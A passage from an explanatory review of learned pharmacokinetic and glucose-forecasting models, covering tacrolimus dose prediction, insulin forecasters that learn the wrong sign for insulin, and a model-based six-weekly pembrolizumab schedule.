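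During training, one penalty keeps the state unchanged when the old and new doses are equal. Another pulls the shifted state towards the state the encoder calculates from the patient's other visit. The researchers don't claim that any of the ten numbers corresponds to a clearance or a volume.

They compared this with two other models. One uses the dose as an input to the differential equation. The other is a dose-event model, which treats each dose as an addition of drug (see the next part). The table gives the median error in exposure after training on pairs of visits.

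| Model | Current dose | Alternative dose |
|---|---|---|
| Two-entry model (two successful runs) | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| Dose as an input to the differential equation | 11.1% | 13.9% |
| Dose-shift model | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| Dose-event model | 12.3% | 15.0% |

With pairs of visits, all four designs work fairly well, and the dose-shift model's lead is about one percentage point over the next best.

Bayesian estimation was more accurate than any of them when its equations were right, with an error of 9.9% at the alternative dose. When its population model wrongly assumed constant clearance, the error was 29.5%, although the model fitted the current visit almost as well. As with phenytoin, clearance changes with dose, so a value that fits the current dose is wrong at other doses. When the dose doubles, a constant-clearance model predicts twice the exposure instead of about 2.7 times, about a quarter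 too low.

Doctors accept errors of up to 20% in tacrolimus exposure. At the alternative dose, the dose-shift model predicted exposure within this limit for 67.5% of patients, compared with 32.9% for Bayesian estimation with the wrong equations. Maurel and colleagues cite a similar problem with the antifungal voriconazole, where models that left out nonlinear clearance led to biased doses.

The comparison is less favourable to learned models than it first appears. Training the dose-shift model requires patients seen at two doses, and a pharmacologist with the same patients could fit both population models and see that saturable elimination explains the data better. Maurel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a learned model may be most useful when nobody can compare the population models this way, for instance when a clinic adopts a published model and has no data of its own at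 several doses. But such a clinic could not train the dose-shift model on its own patients either, and would have to use simulated patients or another hospital's.

It is also uncertain whether tacrolimus elimination saturates at the doses patients take. *Prospective population pharmacokinetic study of tacrolimus in adult recipients* notes that most earlier studies found the drug to be linear, but a saturable model fitted its own data from liver recipients better. Maurel and colleagues warn that titration alone can make a linear drug look nonlinear. Their simulation therefore measures how much error a wrong equation can cause, and the error for real tacrolimus patients could be smaller.

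The dose-shift model was also far too confident. Its 95% prediction intervals for exposure at the alternative dose contained the true value for only 46% of patients. Changing one training setting in a similar version raised coverage to 70% but did not make the predictions more accurate. A doctor could reasonably act on a prediction with an error of 13% if the intervals showed which patients' predictions were uncertain, but these intervals do not.

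### Schedules absent from training

The dose-shift model can only replace one dose with another on the same schedule. It has no state for a patient without the drug, so it cannot start from zero and add doses one at a time. Applying the shift again in the middle of a dosing interval doesn't produce a new absorption peak. Predicting the effect of a missed dose, an extra dose or a change of interval needs a different design.

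Maurel and colleagues' dose-event model splits the latent state into two parts, u for the drug and p for the patient. A dose of amount a changes only the drug part:

u → u + a × b(p),

where a network b calculates the direction and size of the change for that patient. Between doses, the drug part follows

du/dt = f(u, p) − f(0, p) − κu,

where f is another network and κ contains adjustable rates. The patient part stays constant. If u is zero, the first two terms cancel and the third is zero, so a patient without drug stays without drug.

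This looks much like a compartment model, except that f can take almost any shape. Two doses given at the same moment add up, but the network can still learn that elimination slows at high levels. Unlike ConstrainNODE-PK, the model therefore doesn't impose superposition on the concentrations.

The guarantee covers u, not the concentration that a further step calculates from it. In the version used for the two-visit test, that step could return a nonzero concentration when u was zero. At 0.25 mg, this version predicted an exposure of 18 to 21 ng·h/mL, when the true value was about 10. For the tests on new schedules, the researchers fixed this by forcing the concentration to zero when no drug is present.

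Their main comparison was with a neural ODE from Baaz, Sjöberg and Jirstrand's *The Empirical Bayes Variational Autoencoder* (2026), which imitates a population model. An encoder turns each patient's measurements into three numbers that describe how the patient differs from others, like the random deviations η in a population model. The model also estimates the average and spread of these numbers across the population, both of which can depend on characteristics such as age. The neural ODE then calculates the concentrations from the three numbers and the dosing history.

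Baaz and colleagues recognised that such an encoder's output can reflect the dose a patient took rather than a trait of the patient. A patient may have high levels because they clear the drug slowly or because they took a large dose. The researchers therefore first train the differential equation for an average patient, so that the equation alone captures the effect of the dose. They then divide each patient's measurements by the levels predicted for an average patient on the same doses, and give the encoder only these ratios. When they omitted this step in a simpler version of the model, the encoder's three numbers formed separate clusters for patients on different doses, and the population predictions were badly biased.

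The researchers trained the model on simulated patients who took four evenly spaced doses of 400 or 800 mg, then tested it on doses from 350 to 850 mg and on a schedule with shorter gaps. The predicted range of concentrations matched the simulated population well, apart from small errors among the highest concentrations at the largest doses. The researchers caution that this result doesn't show how well the model predicts doses far from the training data. In a conference abstract with the same title, Baaz and colleagues state that the model generalised well to new regimens if they were close to those in training.

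Maurel and colleagues used the same simulated drug but set a harder task. Each model received six samples from one patient on a training schedule and had to predict that patient's exposure on another schedule. After fixing the final design of their dose-event model, they generated new patients and added five schedules they had not used before. These included a 1,200 mg loading dose, a large first dose that brings the drug quickly to its working level, followed by doses of 400 mg.

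| Schedules | Baaz and colleagues' model | Dose-event model |
|---|---|---|
| Five original test schedules | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Five further schedules | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| Loading dose of 1,200 mg (one of the further five) | 91.0% | 7.5% |

Without the loading-dose schedule, the average errors on the other four further schedules are about 14% and 8%, so the loading dose accounts for most of the gap in the second row. That dose was larger than any in training, but this may not fully explain the error, since one of the other four schedules used doses of 1,000 mg. In the training data, each patient's doses were all the same size, so Baaz and colleagues' network had no examples of a large dose followed by small ones. The dose-event model adds every dose to the drug state in the same way, and a dose of 1,200 mg changes the state exactly three times as much as one of 400 mg. Baaz and colleagues' model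 still had an error of 90.0% with 61 samples per patient instead of six, so noisy or sparse measurements were not the cause.

The dose-event model may not work for every large dose. The simulated drug had linear elimination, and repeated 800 mg doses may already have taken the drug state into the range that a single 1,200 mg dose reaches. Maurel and colleagues advise against using any of these models to recommend doses outside the training range.

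They also retested the neural ODE that had predicted T-DM1 levels best across schedules. In this model, each dose also changes the state that describes the patient. On the original five schedules, its error was 40.6%, and it predicted an exposure of zero or less for 10% to 15% of patients. Some of this may come from poor settings. With another way of running the model, tuning on the test schedules themselves cut the error from 77.5% to 18.4%.

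For a drug like tacrolimus, the dose-event model's advantage depended on the number of blood samples. Maurel and colleagues trained on simulated patients who took 2 or 4 mg every 12 hours, and tested on other doses and shorter gaps between them. With 61 samples and linear elimination, the dose-event model's error was 5.1%, compared with 17.1% for Baaz and colleagues' model. Clinics take about three samples, and with six the dose-event model was slightly less accurate than Baaz and colleagues' model, with an error of 17.2% compared with 15.9%.

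With six samples, the dose-event model also placed the peak at the moment of the dose, although the true peak came an hour and a quarter later. No sample fell between the dose and one hour after it, so this error did not worsen the fit. The exposure estimate can still be roughly right, but a doctor who wanted to limit the peak would get the wrong answer.

### When fast eliminators get the high dose

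The tests so far assigned simulated patients to the high dose at random. In a clinic, doctors titrate the dose, so patients who eliminate tacrolimus quickly are given more because their levels are low at first.

Suppose half the patients clear a drug at 50 litres an hour and take 400 mg, while the other half clear it at 100 litres an hour and take 800 mg. Dose divided by clearance gives both groups an exposure of 8 mg·h/L. Doubling any one patient's dose would double that patient's exposure. But a model that compares the groups predicts that doubling the dose makes no difference to exposure, and if each patient has taken only one dose, no measurement contradicts this prediction.

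Maurel and colleagues recreated this by making fast eliminators more likely to receive 800 mg in the training data. On the five original schedules, the error of Baaz and colleagues' model rose from 14.4% to 32.4%. Its error on the training schedules rose only from 13.1% to 14.5%, so checking the fit alone would not have revealed the problem. The dose-event model's error rose from 10.9% to 12.3%.

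To find out what each model had learned, the researchers used a dose-response ratio:

ratio = (predicted exposure at 850 mg / predicted exposure at 350 mg) / (true exposure at 850 mg / true exposure at 350 mg),

with all four exposures for the same patient. A perfect model scores 1. With titrated training data, the dose-event model scored 0.81 and Baaz and colleagues' model 0.46. Raising the dose from 350 to 850 mg multiplies the true exposure by about 2.4, so a ratio of 0.46 means that the model predicted an increase of only about 10%.

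For patients who had given samples on 800 mg, Baaz and colleagues' model predicted an exposure at 350 mg that was typically 88% too high. The dose-event model's predictions for the same change were 8% too high. A doctor using Baaz and colleagues' model to reduce a toxic dose would see little predicted drop in exposure even from a large cut, and might cut the dose further than was safe.

Random assignment does not fully prevent the problem when groups are small. In one training set with 100 patients per dose, the patients on 800 mg happened to eliminate the drug about a third faster than the others, so their exposure was 1.5 times that of the 400 mg group instead of twice. Trained on this set, Baaz and colleagues' model predicted that going from 350 to 850 mg would multiply a patient's exposure by 1.15. Across 27 training sets, the model's dose response varied with the difference in exposure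 between the two groups almost exactly as it would if the model treated that difference as the effect of the dose.

Maurel and colleagues then looked for where the confusion arises. Baaz and colleagues' model uses the first dose to set the expected range of patients, but removing the dose from that step changed nothing. Changing the encoder's input had a much larger effect. The dose-event model's encoder receives each level divided by the patient's dose, but not the dose itself. When the researchers gave it the dose as well, the dose-response ratio fell to 0.49 and the error under titration rose to 31%.

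A model with the same kind of encoder but no split also kept a ratio of 0.85, so keeping the dose out of the encoder seems to do more to counter the effects of titration than splitting the state into drug and patient. The split helped in other ways, mainly on schedules with shorter gaps when there were few samples.

Dividing the level by the dose removes the effect of the dose only if the two are proportional. In the phenytoin example, the level per milligram doubles between 300 and 400 mg a day. An encoder that receives only this quotient would represent the same patient on the higher dose as someone who clears the drug half as fast. On a saturable version of Baaz and colleagues' drug, both models likewise treated slower elimination at the high dose as a trait of the patients who took it, rather than as an effect of saturation. Their predictions for patients moving from 800 to 350 mg were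 28% to 30% too high.

Titration made this worse. With saturable elimination and six samples, the dose-event model's error for the tacrolimus-like drug rose from 17% with random doses to 33% when doses depended on the patient. The model's resistance to titration has therefore been shown only for a linear drug.

Giving the encoder the dose can help with a saturable drug, and Maurel and colleagues did so in the two-visit test. When they used levels divided by the dose there instead, the error at the alternative dose rose from 15% to about 25%. Including the dose therefore improved predictions in this test, although it made them worse in another. It was probably safe in the two-visit test because each training patient had taken two doses, so the data showed directly how a change of dose affects one person.

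### Ninety-one pairs of visits

Hospital records include patients who have taken several doses, but their health has usually changed between doses. Maurel and colleagues found 32 kidney recipients with enough blood samples at two or more visits, which gave 91 pairs of consecutive visits. The dose changed by at least 20% in 51 of those pairs. Each method received three blood samples from one visit and the dose at the next, and predicted the exposure at that next visit.

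The neural models had been trained on simulated patients. The researchers also fine-tuned them by continuing the training on pairs of visits from the other 31 patients, then tested them on the one left out. They compared the results with Bayesian estimation and two simple rules. One rule multiplies the measured exposure by the ratio of the new dose to the old, and the other assumes that exposure will not change.

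| Method | Median error, all pairs | Median error, dose changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dose-shift model, simulated patients only | 32.6% | 38.1% |
| Dose-shift model, fine-tuned | 21.1% | 22.4% |
| Dose-event model, fine-tuned | 21.6% | 24.4% |
| Bayesian estimation | 24.5% | 25.5% |
| Exposure proportional to dose | 24.8% | 26.4% |
| Exposure unchanged | 23.4% | 23.4% |

Bayesian estimation had an error of 5.2% at the visit that supplied the samples and almost five times that at the next one. The fine-tuned dose-shift model had the lowest error and was more accurate than Bayesian estimation for 24 of the 32 patients. But the group was small, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two methods ran from about 11 percentage points in favour of the dose-shift model to 2.5 points against it. Where the dose had changed, the dose-shift model was hardly better than assuming that exposure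 stayed the same.

A rule that ignores the dose does so well here because doctors were mostly lowering doses for patients whose clearance was falling, and the effects of the two changes on exposure nearly cancelled. Between visits, patients' haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells, rose by a median of 2.3 percentage points. In the published model of tacrolimus, a rise like this lowers clearance to about 78% of its earlier value. Where doctors changed the dose, the median new dose was 71% of the old one. Dividing 0.71 by 0.78 gives 0.91, so a typical patient's exposure would fall by only 9%.

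The other methods' errors fit this explanation. After a dose change, Bayesian estimation's exposure predictions were typically 21% too low, because it applied the lower dose to the old clearance. Giving it the new haematocrit made its predictions 8% too high across all pairs and raised its median error to 31.5%. Haematocrit was not the only thing that had changed, since the patients' doses of corticosteroids, which they also take to prevent rejection, had fallen in 82 of the 91 pairs.

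Fine-tuning reduced the dose-shift model's typical underestimate from 33% to 5% after a dose change. Some of this improvement may come from a better estimate of the dose's effect, but the model could also have learned that exposure usually falls less than the dose in the months after a transplant. That would improve its predictions of the next visit in similar patients, but it would also make the model underestimate the effect of a dose cut in a patient whose clearance is stable. The 91 pairs cannot show how much each explanation contributed, because the dose and the patient's condition usually changed together.

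## Insulin: two networks of equal accuracy that disagree on what a dose does

In the tacrolimus records, a new dose usually coincided with changes in the patient, so their effects could not be fully separated. An insulin dose usually coincides with a meal. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump. A slow background supply, called basal insulin, covers the night and the hours between meals. Larger single doses, called boluses, cover meals and correct high readings. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over time, and too much can cause seizures, coma or death.

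Many patients wear a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes. A forecaster is a model that predicts glucose, often 30 or 60 minutes ahead, from these readings and records of insulin and food. An accurate forecast may be enough to warn that glucose is about to fall too low. But to recommend a dose, a program has to compare forecasts for several doses, only one of which the patient will take.

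The standard formula for a bolus shows why patient records say little about the other doses. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, give it as

dose = carbohydrate / CR + (glucose − target) / CF − insulin still active.

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF, the correction factor, is the fall in glucose that one unit produces. People who follow this formula take more insulin when they eat more or when their glucose is already high, so large doses and high glucose tend to appear together in the records.

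Suppose a woman takes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. In the hour after a meal, each gram raises her glucose by 2 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 10. A forecaster with these effects predicts that a meal of 60 grams with 6 units will raise her glucose by 120 − 60 = 60 mg/dL. A second forecaster, in which food does nothing and each unit of insulin raises glucose by 10 mg/dL, also predicts a rise of 60. The two agree on every meal as long as she keeps to her ratio. If she takes one unit without food, the first predicts a fall of 10 mg/dL and the second a rise of 10.

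### One patient and two networks

Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, found this disagreement between two networks trained on the same real patient's records. They chose this patient from the 12 people in the public OhioT1DM dataset because she had logged her meals and insulin most thoroughly. They trained both networks on her first six weeks of records and tested them on the last ten days.

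Both networks were LSTMs that took glucose, insulin and carbohydrate as inputs. One also had a fixed layer that converted each dose into the insulin still active over the next six hours, and each meal into the carbohydrate still to be absorbed. Insulin and food follow different curves even when a patient takes them at the same time, so this layer makes their effects easier to tell apart.

Prendin and colleagues applied SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to find out how each network used its inputs. SHAP is a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. For each input, it measures how much the prediction changes when that input is added to each possible group of the others, then takes a weighted average of those changes. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by its difference from its average. If each unit of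 insulin lowers a forecast by 10 mg/dL, and a dose is 5 units above average, SHAP assigns −50 mg/dL to insulin.

The researchers then put each network into a simple dosing program. If glucose was above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal, the program tried a range of correction doses and chose the one with the lowest value of

(forecast − 120)² + 10 × dose².

Five post-meal periods in the test data were suitable. For each, the researchers fitted glucose and insulin equations to the patient's records, then reran the equations with the suggested doses. The last two rows of the table give medians over the five periods for programs that used 30-minute forecasts.

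| | Plain network | Network with absorption curves |
|---|---|---|
| Error at 30 minutes (root mean square, mg/dL) | 21.43 | 21.67 |
| Error at 60 minutes (root mean square, mg/dL) | 33.16 | 33.45 |
| Effect of insulin on the forecast, by SHAP | mostly upward | mostly downward |
| Correction insulin suggested (units) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 60.9% | 80.7% |

The plain network was slightly more accurate, but its program never suggested any insulin. More insulin moved its forecast further above 120, so a dose of zero always scored best. Someone choosing between the networks by forecast error alone would have picked the one that was useless for dosing.

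Five periods from one patient can show that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The improvement with the other network is weaker evidence than the failure, because insulin always lowers glucose in the equations used for the rerun. The size of the suggested doses was less certain than their direction. With 60-minute forecasts, the same design suggested a median of 2.4 units instead of 4.3 for the same patient and meals.

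SHAP describes the network, not the patient's body, because it is calculated only from the network's outputs and input data. Prendin and colleagues give the example of exercise that lowers glucose after meals. A network trained on such records could learn that carbohydrate lowers glucose, and SHAP would show that effect accurately. A reader would need to know physiology to recognise it as an error.

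When inputs are correlated, SHAP can even give the wrong sign for a correct model. Suppose the average input to the woman's correct forecaster is 10 grams of carbohydrate and 1 unit of insulin. For her meal of 60 grams, the linear rule assigns +100 mg/dL to food and −50 to insulin. Another version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs with whatever usually accompanies the known ones. In her records, 6 units always come with 60 grams, so either input can be inferred from the other, and this version assigns +25 mg/dL to each, even though insulin lowers glucose. The review *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction* warns that such explanations can be unstable when predictors are correlated, and that they are not causal.

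A more direct test is to change only the insulin input and see whether the forecast rises or falls. Prendin and colleagues' dosing program did this every time it compared doses, and its results agreed with SHAP.

### Scoring a model on the order of its forecasts

Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, made this kind of comparison part of the training. They first showed the problem on an artificial system,

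dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂,

in which x₂ was always 1.5 times x₁, apart from a tiny random difference. The data then look almost the same as data from dy/dt = −y − 0.5x₁. When trained only to predict y, a hybrid neural ODE could not reliably tell which input raised y and which lowered it, although its structure correctly specified which quantities could affect which.

Their remedy is a training loss with two parts:

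L = (1 − α) × L_prediction + α × L_ranking.

L_prediction is the mean squared forecast error. To compute L_ranking, the model forecasts the same person's glucose under three alternative treatments, and the researchers specify in advance which treatment should give the highest average. The three predicted averages m₁, m₂ and m₃ are converted into probabilities proportional to e^(φm), where φ controls how sharply the probabilities separate. L_ranking is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct treatment. α ranges from 0, where only the forecast error counts, to 1, where only the ranking counts.

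The data covered 143 exercise sessions by 78 adults with type 1 diabetes. From four hours of records, the models predicted glucose in the 30 minutes after exercise. The sets of alternatives were:

- 0, 50 or 100 grams of added carbohydrate
- 0, 2.5 or 5 units of added insulin
- no change, 50 grams of carbohydrate or 10 units of insulin
- three heart-rate patterns from different kinds of exercise.

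Random guessing picks the wrong alternative 67% of the time. When Zou and colleagues trained only on forecast error, most of the hybrid and purely learned models did no better than that. Adding the ranking loss reduced ranking errors in all these models. The errors fell fastest in the hybrids, whose forecast error stayed about the same over a wide range of α.

To check whether the models had learned to rank only the kinds of changes they were trained on, the researchers trained them on changes in food alone and insulin alone, then tested them on 45 grams of carbohydrate combined with 2.25, 3 or 4.5 units of insulin. Most models ranked these combinations better with the ranking loss than without it. Even with 20% of the training rankings corrupted, a hybrid model made fewer ranking errors than one trained on forecasts alone.

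However, the correct rankings came from medical knowledge, because no participant repeated the same half hour with three different treatments. A model also gets full marks if it predicts higher glucose with no added insulin than with 2.5 or 5 units, even if it puts those two doses in the wrong order or predicts a difference of 1 mg/dL where the true one is 50.

### Doses that patients did not take

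In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) also worked with real records, from 25 people whose pumps adjusted their insulin automatically. They trained a neural network alongside a simple equation for each person's glucose G:

dG/dt = −k(G − G₀) − S × active insulin + c × active carbohydrate.

G₀ is the level that person's glucose tends to return to, and S and c cannot be negative. Training penalised disagreement between the network and the equation, which encourages the right signs but does not guarantee them, because the final forecast comes from the network.

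The researchers then added up to 2 units of insulin to the input at moments when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL. For the typical participant, the forecast fell or stayed the same in 85% of cases. Because an unchanged forecast counted as correct, a network whose forecasts did not depend on insulin would have scored 100%. Passing this test, like passing the zero-dose test, is therefore less informative than failing it.

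Namazi and Shakeri (2026) could also check the size of the response in *From Prediction to Practice*, because they used simulated patients. Their 100 virtual adults came from UVA/Padova, a widely used simulator of type 1 diabetes, and had a simulated pump controller. The researchers trained the forecasters on ordinary records, then reran four-hour periods with the same meals but different insulin.

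For changes in the basal rate, six of the seven forecasters predicted the right direction of the effect in only 5% to 10% of cases. The seventh could not respond to insulin at all, but its error in the size of the effect was 52 mg/dL, compared with 87 to 141 for the others, so predicting no effect was more accurate than predicting one in the wrong direction. For changes in boluses, the same six forecasters predicted the right direction in 48% to 86% of cases.

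The controller's behaviour probably explains the reversal. In the ordinary records, each additional unit of basal insulin went with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher, because the controller delivers more when glucose is high or rising. When the researchers changed the insulin themselves, each additional unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. Titration caused the same kind of confusion with tacrolimus.

*Interventional Flow Matching* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri, 2026) penalises responses to insulin that have the wrong sign or an implausible size. During training, it calculates the network's response to a unit of insulin at each moment and adds a penalty if the response lies outside −60 to −30 mg/dL. This also penalises a network that ignores insulin.

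They tested the method on 100 virtual adults from the same simulator, adding 2 units of insulin in one run and 50 grams of carbohydrate in another. Without the penalty, the network correctly predicted that insulin would lower glucose and carbohydrate would raise it at 0.2% of the time steps they scored. With the penalty, it did so at about 92%, but the error of its ordinary two-hour forecasts rose from 18 to about 24 mg/dL. The researchers did not compare the predicted responses with the simulator's own, so the results show that the responses were plausible but not that they were accurate.

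Cai and colleagues instead make it a strict condition that more insulin always lowers the next predicted glucose value. Their forecast adds a straight-line part to a flexible part learned from the data, and they require the line to fall with insulin more steeply than the flexible part could ever rise. In ten virtual adults who miscounted their carbohydrate by up to 30%, doses based on this model kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for about 90% of the time, compared with 86% for the standard formula. The program also kept each dose close to the previous one and allowed for insulin still active, which would limit the harm if the model got the size of insulin's effect wrong.

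The table shows where each study got its answer about the altered doses.

| Study | Patients | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prendin and colleagues | 1 real | Equations fitted to the patient |
| Zou and colleagues | 78 real | Known order of effects |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 real | Known direction |
| Namazi and Shakeri | 100 simulated | Simulator |
| Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues | 100 simulated | Known direction and order |
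| Cai and colleagues | 10 simulated | Simulator |

None of these studies measured what happened when a real patient took the altered dose. Cai and colleagues also calculated advice from the records of 95 real patients, but only to see whether it looked safe and plausible. Reversed effects also appear in networks that Prendin, Zou and their colleagues trained on real records, so the evidence for them does not depend on simulators. The evidence about the size of the effect and the benefit of the suggested doses comes entirely from simulated responses.

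The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the UVA/Padova simulator in place of preclinical trials for automated insulin systems, and the simulator's latest version tracks more than 30 quantities. But Zou and colleagues point out that it misses important patterns in real data, and it made ranking errors of its own in their exercise test. Cai and colleagues could not test their method for long-acting basal insulin because the simulator does not model it.

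### The right direction and the wrong dose

Patients already know that more insulin lowers their glucose, but to choose a dose they need to know by how much. Some researchers argue instead that direction and order are what matter. Zou and colleagues say that doctors need the order of the treatments, and that precise effects are nearly impossible to estimate when sleep, stress and other influences go unrecorded. This view is reasonable if the model only has to rule out absurd advice, rather than help choose a dose.

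In Namazi and Shakeri's tests, the forecaster with the best record on the direction of bolus effects, a linear model called ARIMAX, was right in 86% of cases. But it picked the best of 14 bolus options in 6% of episodes, about as often as random choice would. Their definition of "best" may favour large doses because it ignores low glucose after the first four hours, but the forecaster still chose poorly when they excluded the largest doses.

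A man has a glucose level of 260 mg/dL and a target of 140, with no food or active insulin in his body. Each unit of insulin lowers his glucose by 40 mg/dL, so he needs 3 units. The table shows what happens if a program uses a different figure for this effect in the standard formula.

| Effect of one unit in the model (mg/dL) | Suggested dose (units) | Resulting glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | 260 |
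| −60 | 2 | 180 |
| −40 (correct) | 3 | 140 |
| −30 | 4 | 100 |
| −20 | 6 | 20 |

The model with the wrong sign leaves his glucose high, as in Prendin and colleagues' test. The model that has the right sign but halves the true effect leads to twice the right dose, and a glucose level anywhere near 20 mg/dL could kill him. In this case, checking the direction of the predicted effect would catch only the less dangerous error.

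Errors of this size do occur. In Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues' comparison, a neural ODE trained with Zou and colleagues' ranking loss scored 94% on direction. But 2 extra units changed its forecast by an average of only 1.1 mg/dL over two hours. Insulin acts slowly, so the true change would also be modest. Namazi and Shakeri use this formula for the insulin still active t minutes after a dose:

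active insulin = dose × (1 + t/100) × e^(−t/100).

If glucose falls in proportion to the insulin used up, 2 units would lower the man's glucose by about 11 mg/dL on average over the first two hours. For a patient like him, the neural ODE's response would be about a tenth of the true one. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues' own network, with its penalty on size, predicted a drop of 6 to 8 mg/dL.

A model can also get the sign and total effect of insulin right but the timing wrong. Two hours after the man takes his 3 units, about 2 are still active and his glucose is about 220 mg/dL. The remaining insulin will bring him to 140, so he should take nothing more. In a model where insulin acts twice as fast, only 0.9 units would remain, and the formula would give another 1.1, which would take him to about 98 mg/dL. If all the insulin were used up in the model, the formula would give 2 more units,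 and he would end at 60 mg/dL, below the safe range.

The predicted direction of insulin's effect can change over the course of a forecast. *SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) reports that extra insulin first raised the predicted glucose and then lowered it. The paper cautions against reading this as cause and effect, because only about a third of the correction boluses in its data were isolated. A program that chose doses from the early part of such a forecast would get the direction wrong, even though a test at the end of the forecast could find it correct.

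Ordinary records may not be enough to correct the size of insulin's effect for each patient. When Zhang and colleagues fitted their equation to individual participants, their estimates of this effect were less stable than their estimates of the person's usual glucose level. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues use the same bounds for everyone. These bounds span a twofold range and apply to the network's momentary response, but that range would be too wide for the total effect of a unit. If a unit lowers a patient's glucose by 60 mg/dL and the model predicts 30, the suggested dose is twice what the patient needs.

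## Pembrolizumab every six weeks: a schedule authorised on a model and then measured

The insulin studies had no measurements from real patients on the altered doses, but such measurements exist for the cancer drug pembrolizumab. A company predicted blood levels on a schedule that no patient had received, European regulators authorised the schedule based on that prediction, and doctors then measured the levels in 101 patients. The model was an ordinary population model without a neural network, so the case shows how much evidence a learned model would have to match.

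Pembrolizumab, which Merck sells as Keytruda, is an antibody that blocks PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells from attacking a tumour. Doctors first gave 2 mg per kilogram of body weight into a vein every three weeks, and later a fixed 200 mg at the same interval. Merck then proposed 400 mg every six weeks, which keeps the average weekly dose the same and halves the number of clinic visits. Lala, Li and colleagues (2020) compared the schedules by simulation in *A six-weekly dosing schedule for pembrolizumab in patients with cancer*. The simulations drew on data from 2,993 patients with melanoma or lung cancer in five trials, according to Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2024) in *Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma*.

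### Six weeks of decline from three-week data

Measurements on a three-week schedule can determine the levels on a six-week one if they start from the first dose, but steady-state measurements alone cannot. Pembrolizumab has a half-life of about three weeks, so a first dose of 200 mg leaves 100 mg in the body just before the second infusion. Just before the third infusion, the body contains 150 mg. The second dose accounts for 100 mg of this, so the other 50 mg must be what remains of the first dose after six weeks. A dose of 400 mg would leave twice as much, so the first six-week cycle should end with 100 mg in the body.

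This subtraction is valid only if superposition holds. Superposition often fails for antibodies at low doses, when binding to the target removes a large share of the drug. At the doses in pembrolizumab's trials, the drug occupies most of its target, so this loss matters little and elimination is nearly proportional to concentration.

The trials covered a wide enough range of doses to reveal a departure from this pattern. Freshwater, Kondic and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of dosing strategy for pembrolizumab for oncology indications*, list 2 mg/kg every three weeks, 10 mg/kg every three weeks and 10 mg/kg every two weeks. The highest of these schedules gives 7.5 times as much drug per week as the lowest. If elimination had saturated within this range, a model with a single clearance would have fitted some of the doses badly.

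The table gives a rough estimate of the amount of drug in the body at steady state, assuming one compartment, a half-life of exactly three weeks and a 70 kg patient.

| Schedule | Average (mg) | Peak (mg) | Trough (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg/kg every three weeks | 200 | 280 | 140 |
| 200 mg every three weeks | 290 | 400 | 200 |
| 400 mg every six weeks | 290 | 530 | 130 |
| 10 mg/kg every two weeks | 1,510 | 1,890 | 1,190 |

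The six-week schedule gives the same average drug concentration as 200 mg every three weeks, but its peak is a third higher and its trough a third lower. The trough is still close to that of the original 2 mg/kg schedule, and the peak is far below that of the highest dose tested. Lala and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a much more detailed model. In Cohen and colleagues' summary, exposure would be similar to that on the two older three-week schedules and lower than on 10 mg/kg every two weeks.

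The concern with six-weekly pembrolizumab is a long period at a low drug level, rather than at a high one as with trastuzumab emtansine. On the rough figures, a patient on the six-week schedule has less than 200 mg in the body for the last 12 days of each cycle. Patients on 2 mg/kg every three weeks were below 200 mg for about 11 days at a time, so the trials had already included very similar periods at a low level.

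### From blood levels to benefit

Matching the blood levels is useful only if those levels determine how well the drug works. Freshwater and colleagues report that response rates, survival and safety were similar on all three weight-based schedules. The exposure-response relation was flat, meaning patients with higher exposure did not have more tumour shrinkage or more immune-related side effects.

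The relation should be flat if the drug already blocks nearly all of its target. Suppose the effect follows C/(C₅₀ + C), as in the opening section, and reaches half its maximum with only 10 mg in the body. The effect is then 95% of its maximum with 200 mg and 93% with 130 mg, so a 20% error in the predicted trough would hardly change it. The same error would matter much more for a drug with a narrow therapeutic range, such as phenytoin.

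Comparing patients who received the same dose does not reliably show whether exposure matters. Patients with advanced disease often clear antibodies faster, so low levels and poor survival can occur together even if the low levels do no harm. Doctors' dose adjustments created a similar problem with tacrolimus. Comparing randomly assigned doses, as several pembrolizumab trials did, gives better evidence because a patient's illness cannot influence the dose. The similar results at 2 and 10 mg/kg are therefore fairly strong evidence that more drug does not help.

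Trials at higher doses are weaker evidence about lower exposures, because the relation between exposure and response could turn steep just below the lowest exposure tested. The six-week schedule is defensible on this point because its trough stays near that of 2 mg/kg. The same argument would not support 400 mg every twelve weeks, which by the rough calculation would leave about 27 mg at the trough, a fifth of the lowest level in the table.

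The patients in the model also all had melanoma or lung cancer, but Merck wanted the schedule for every cancer that pembrolizumab treats. The usual justification is that the antibody acts on immune cells, which are much the same whatever the tumour. That is a good reason to expect similar blood levels and a similar occupancy of PD-1, but it doesn't establish the benefit in each cancer. Pembrolizumab was at least known to work at the older doses, whereas hydroxychloroquine was not known to work against COVID-19 when modellers designed schedules for it.

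### One European decision and two American ones

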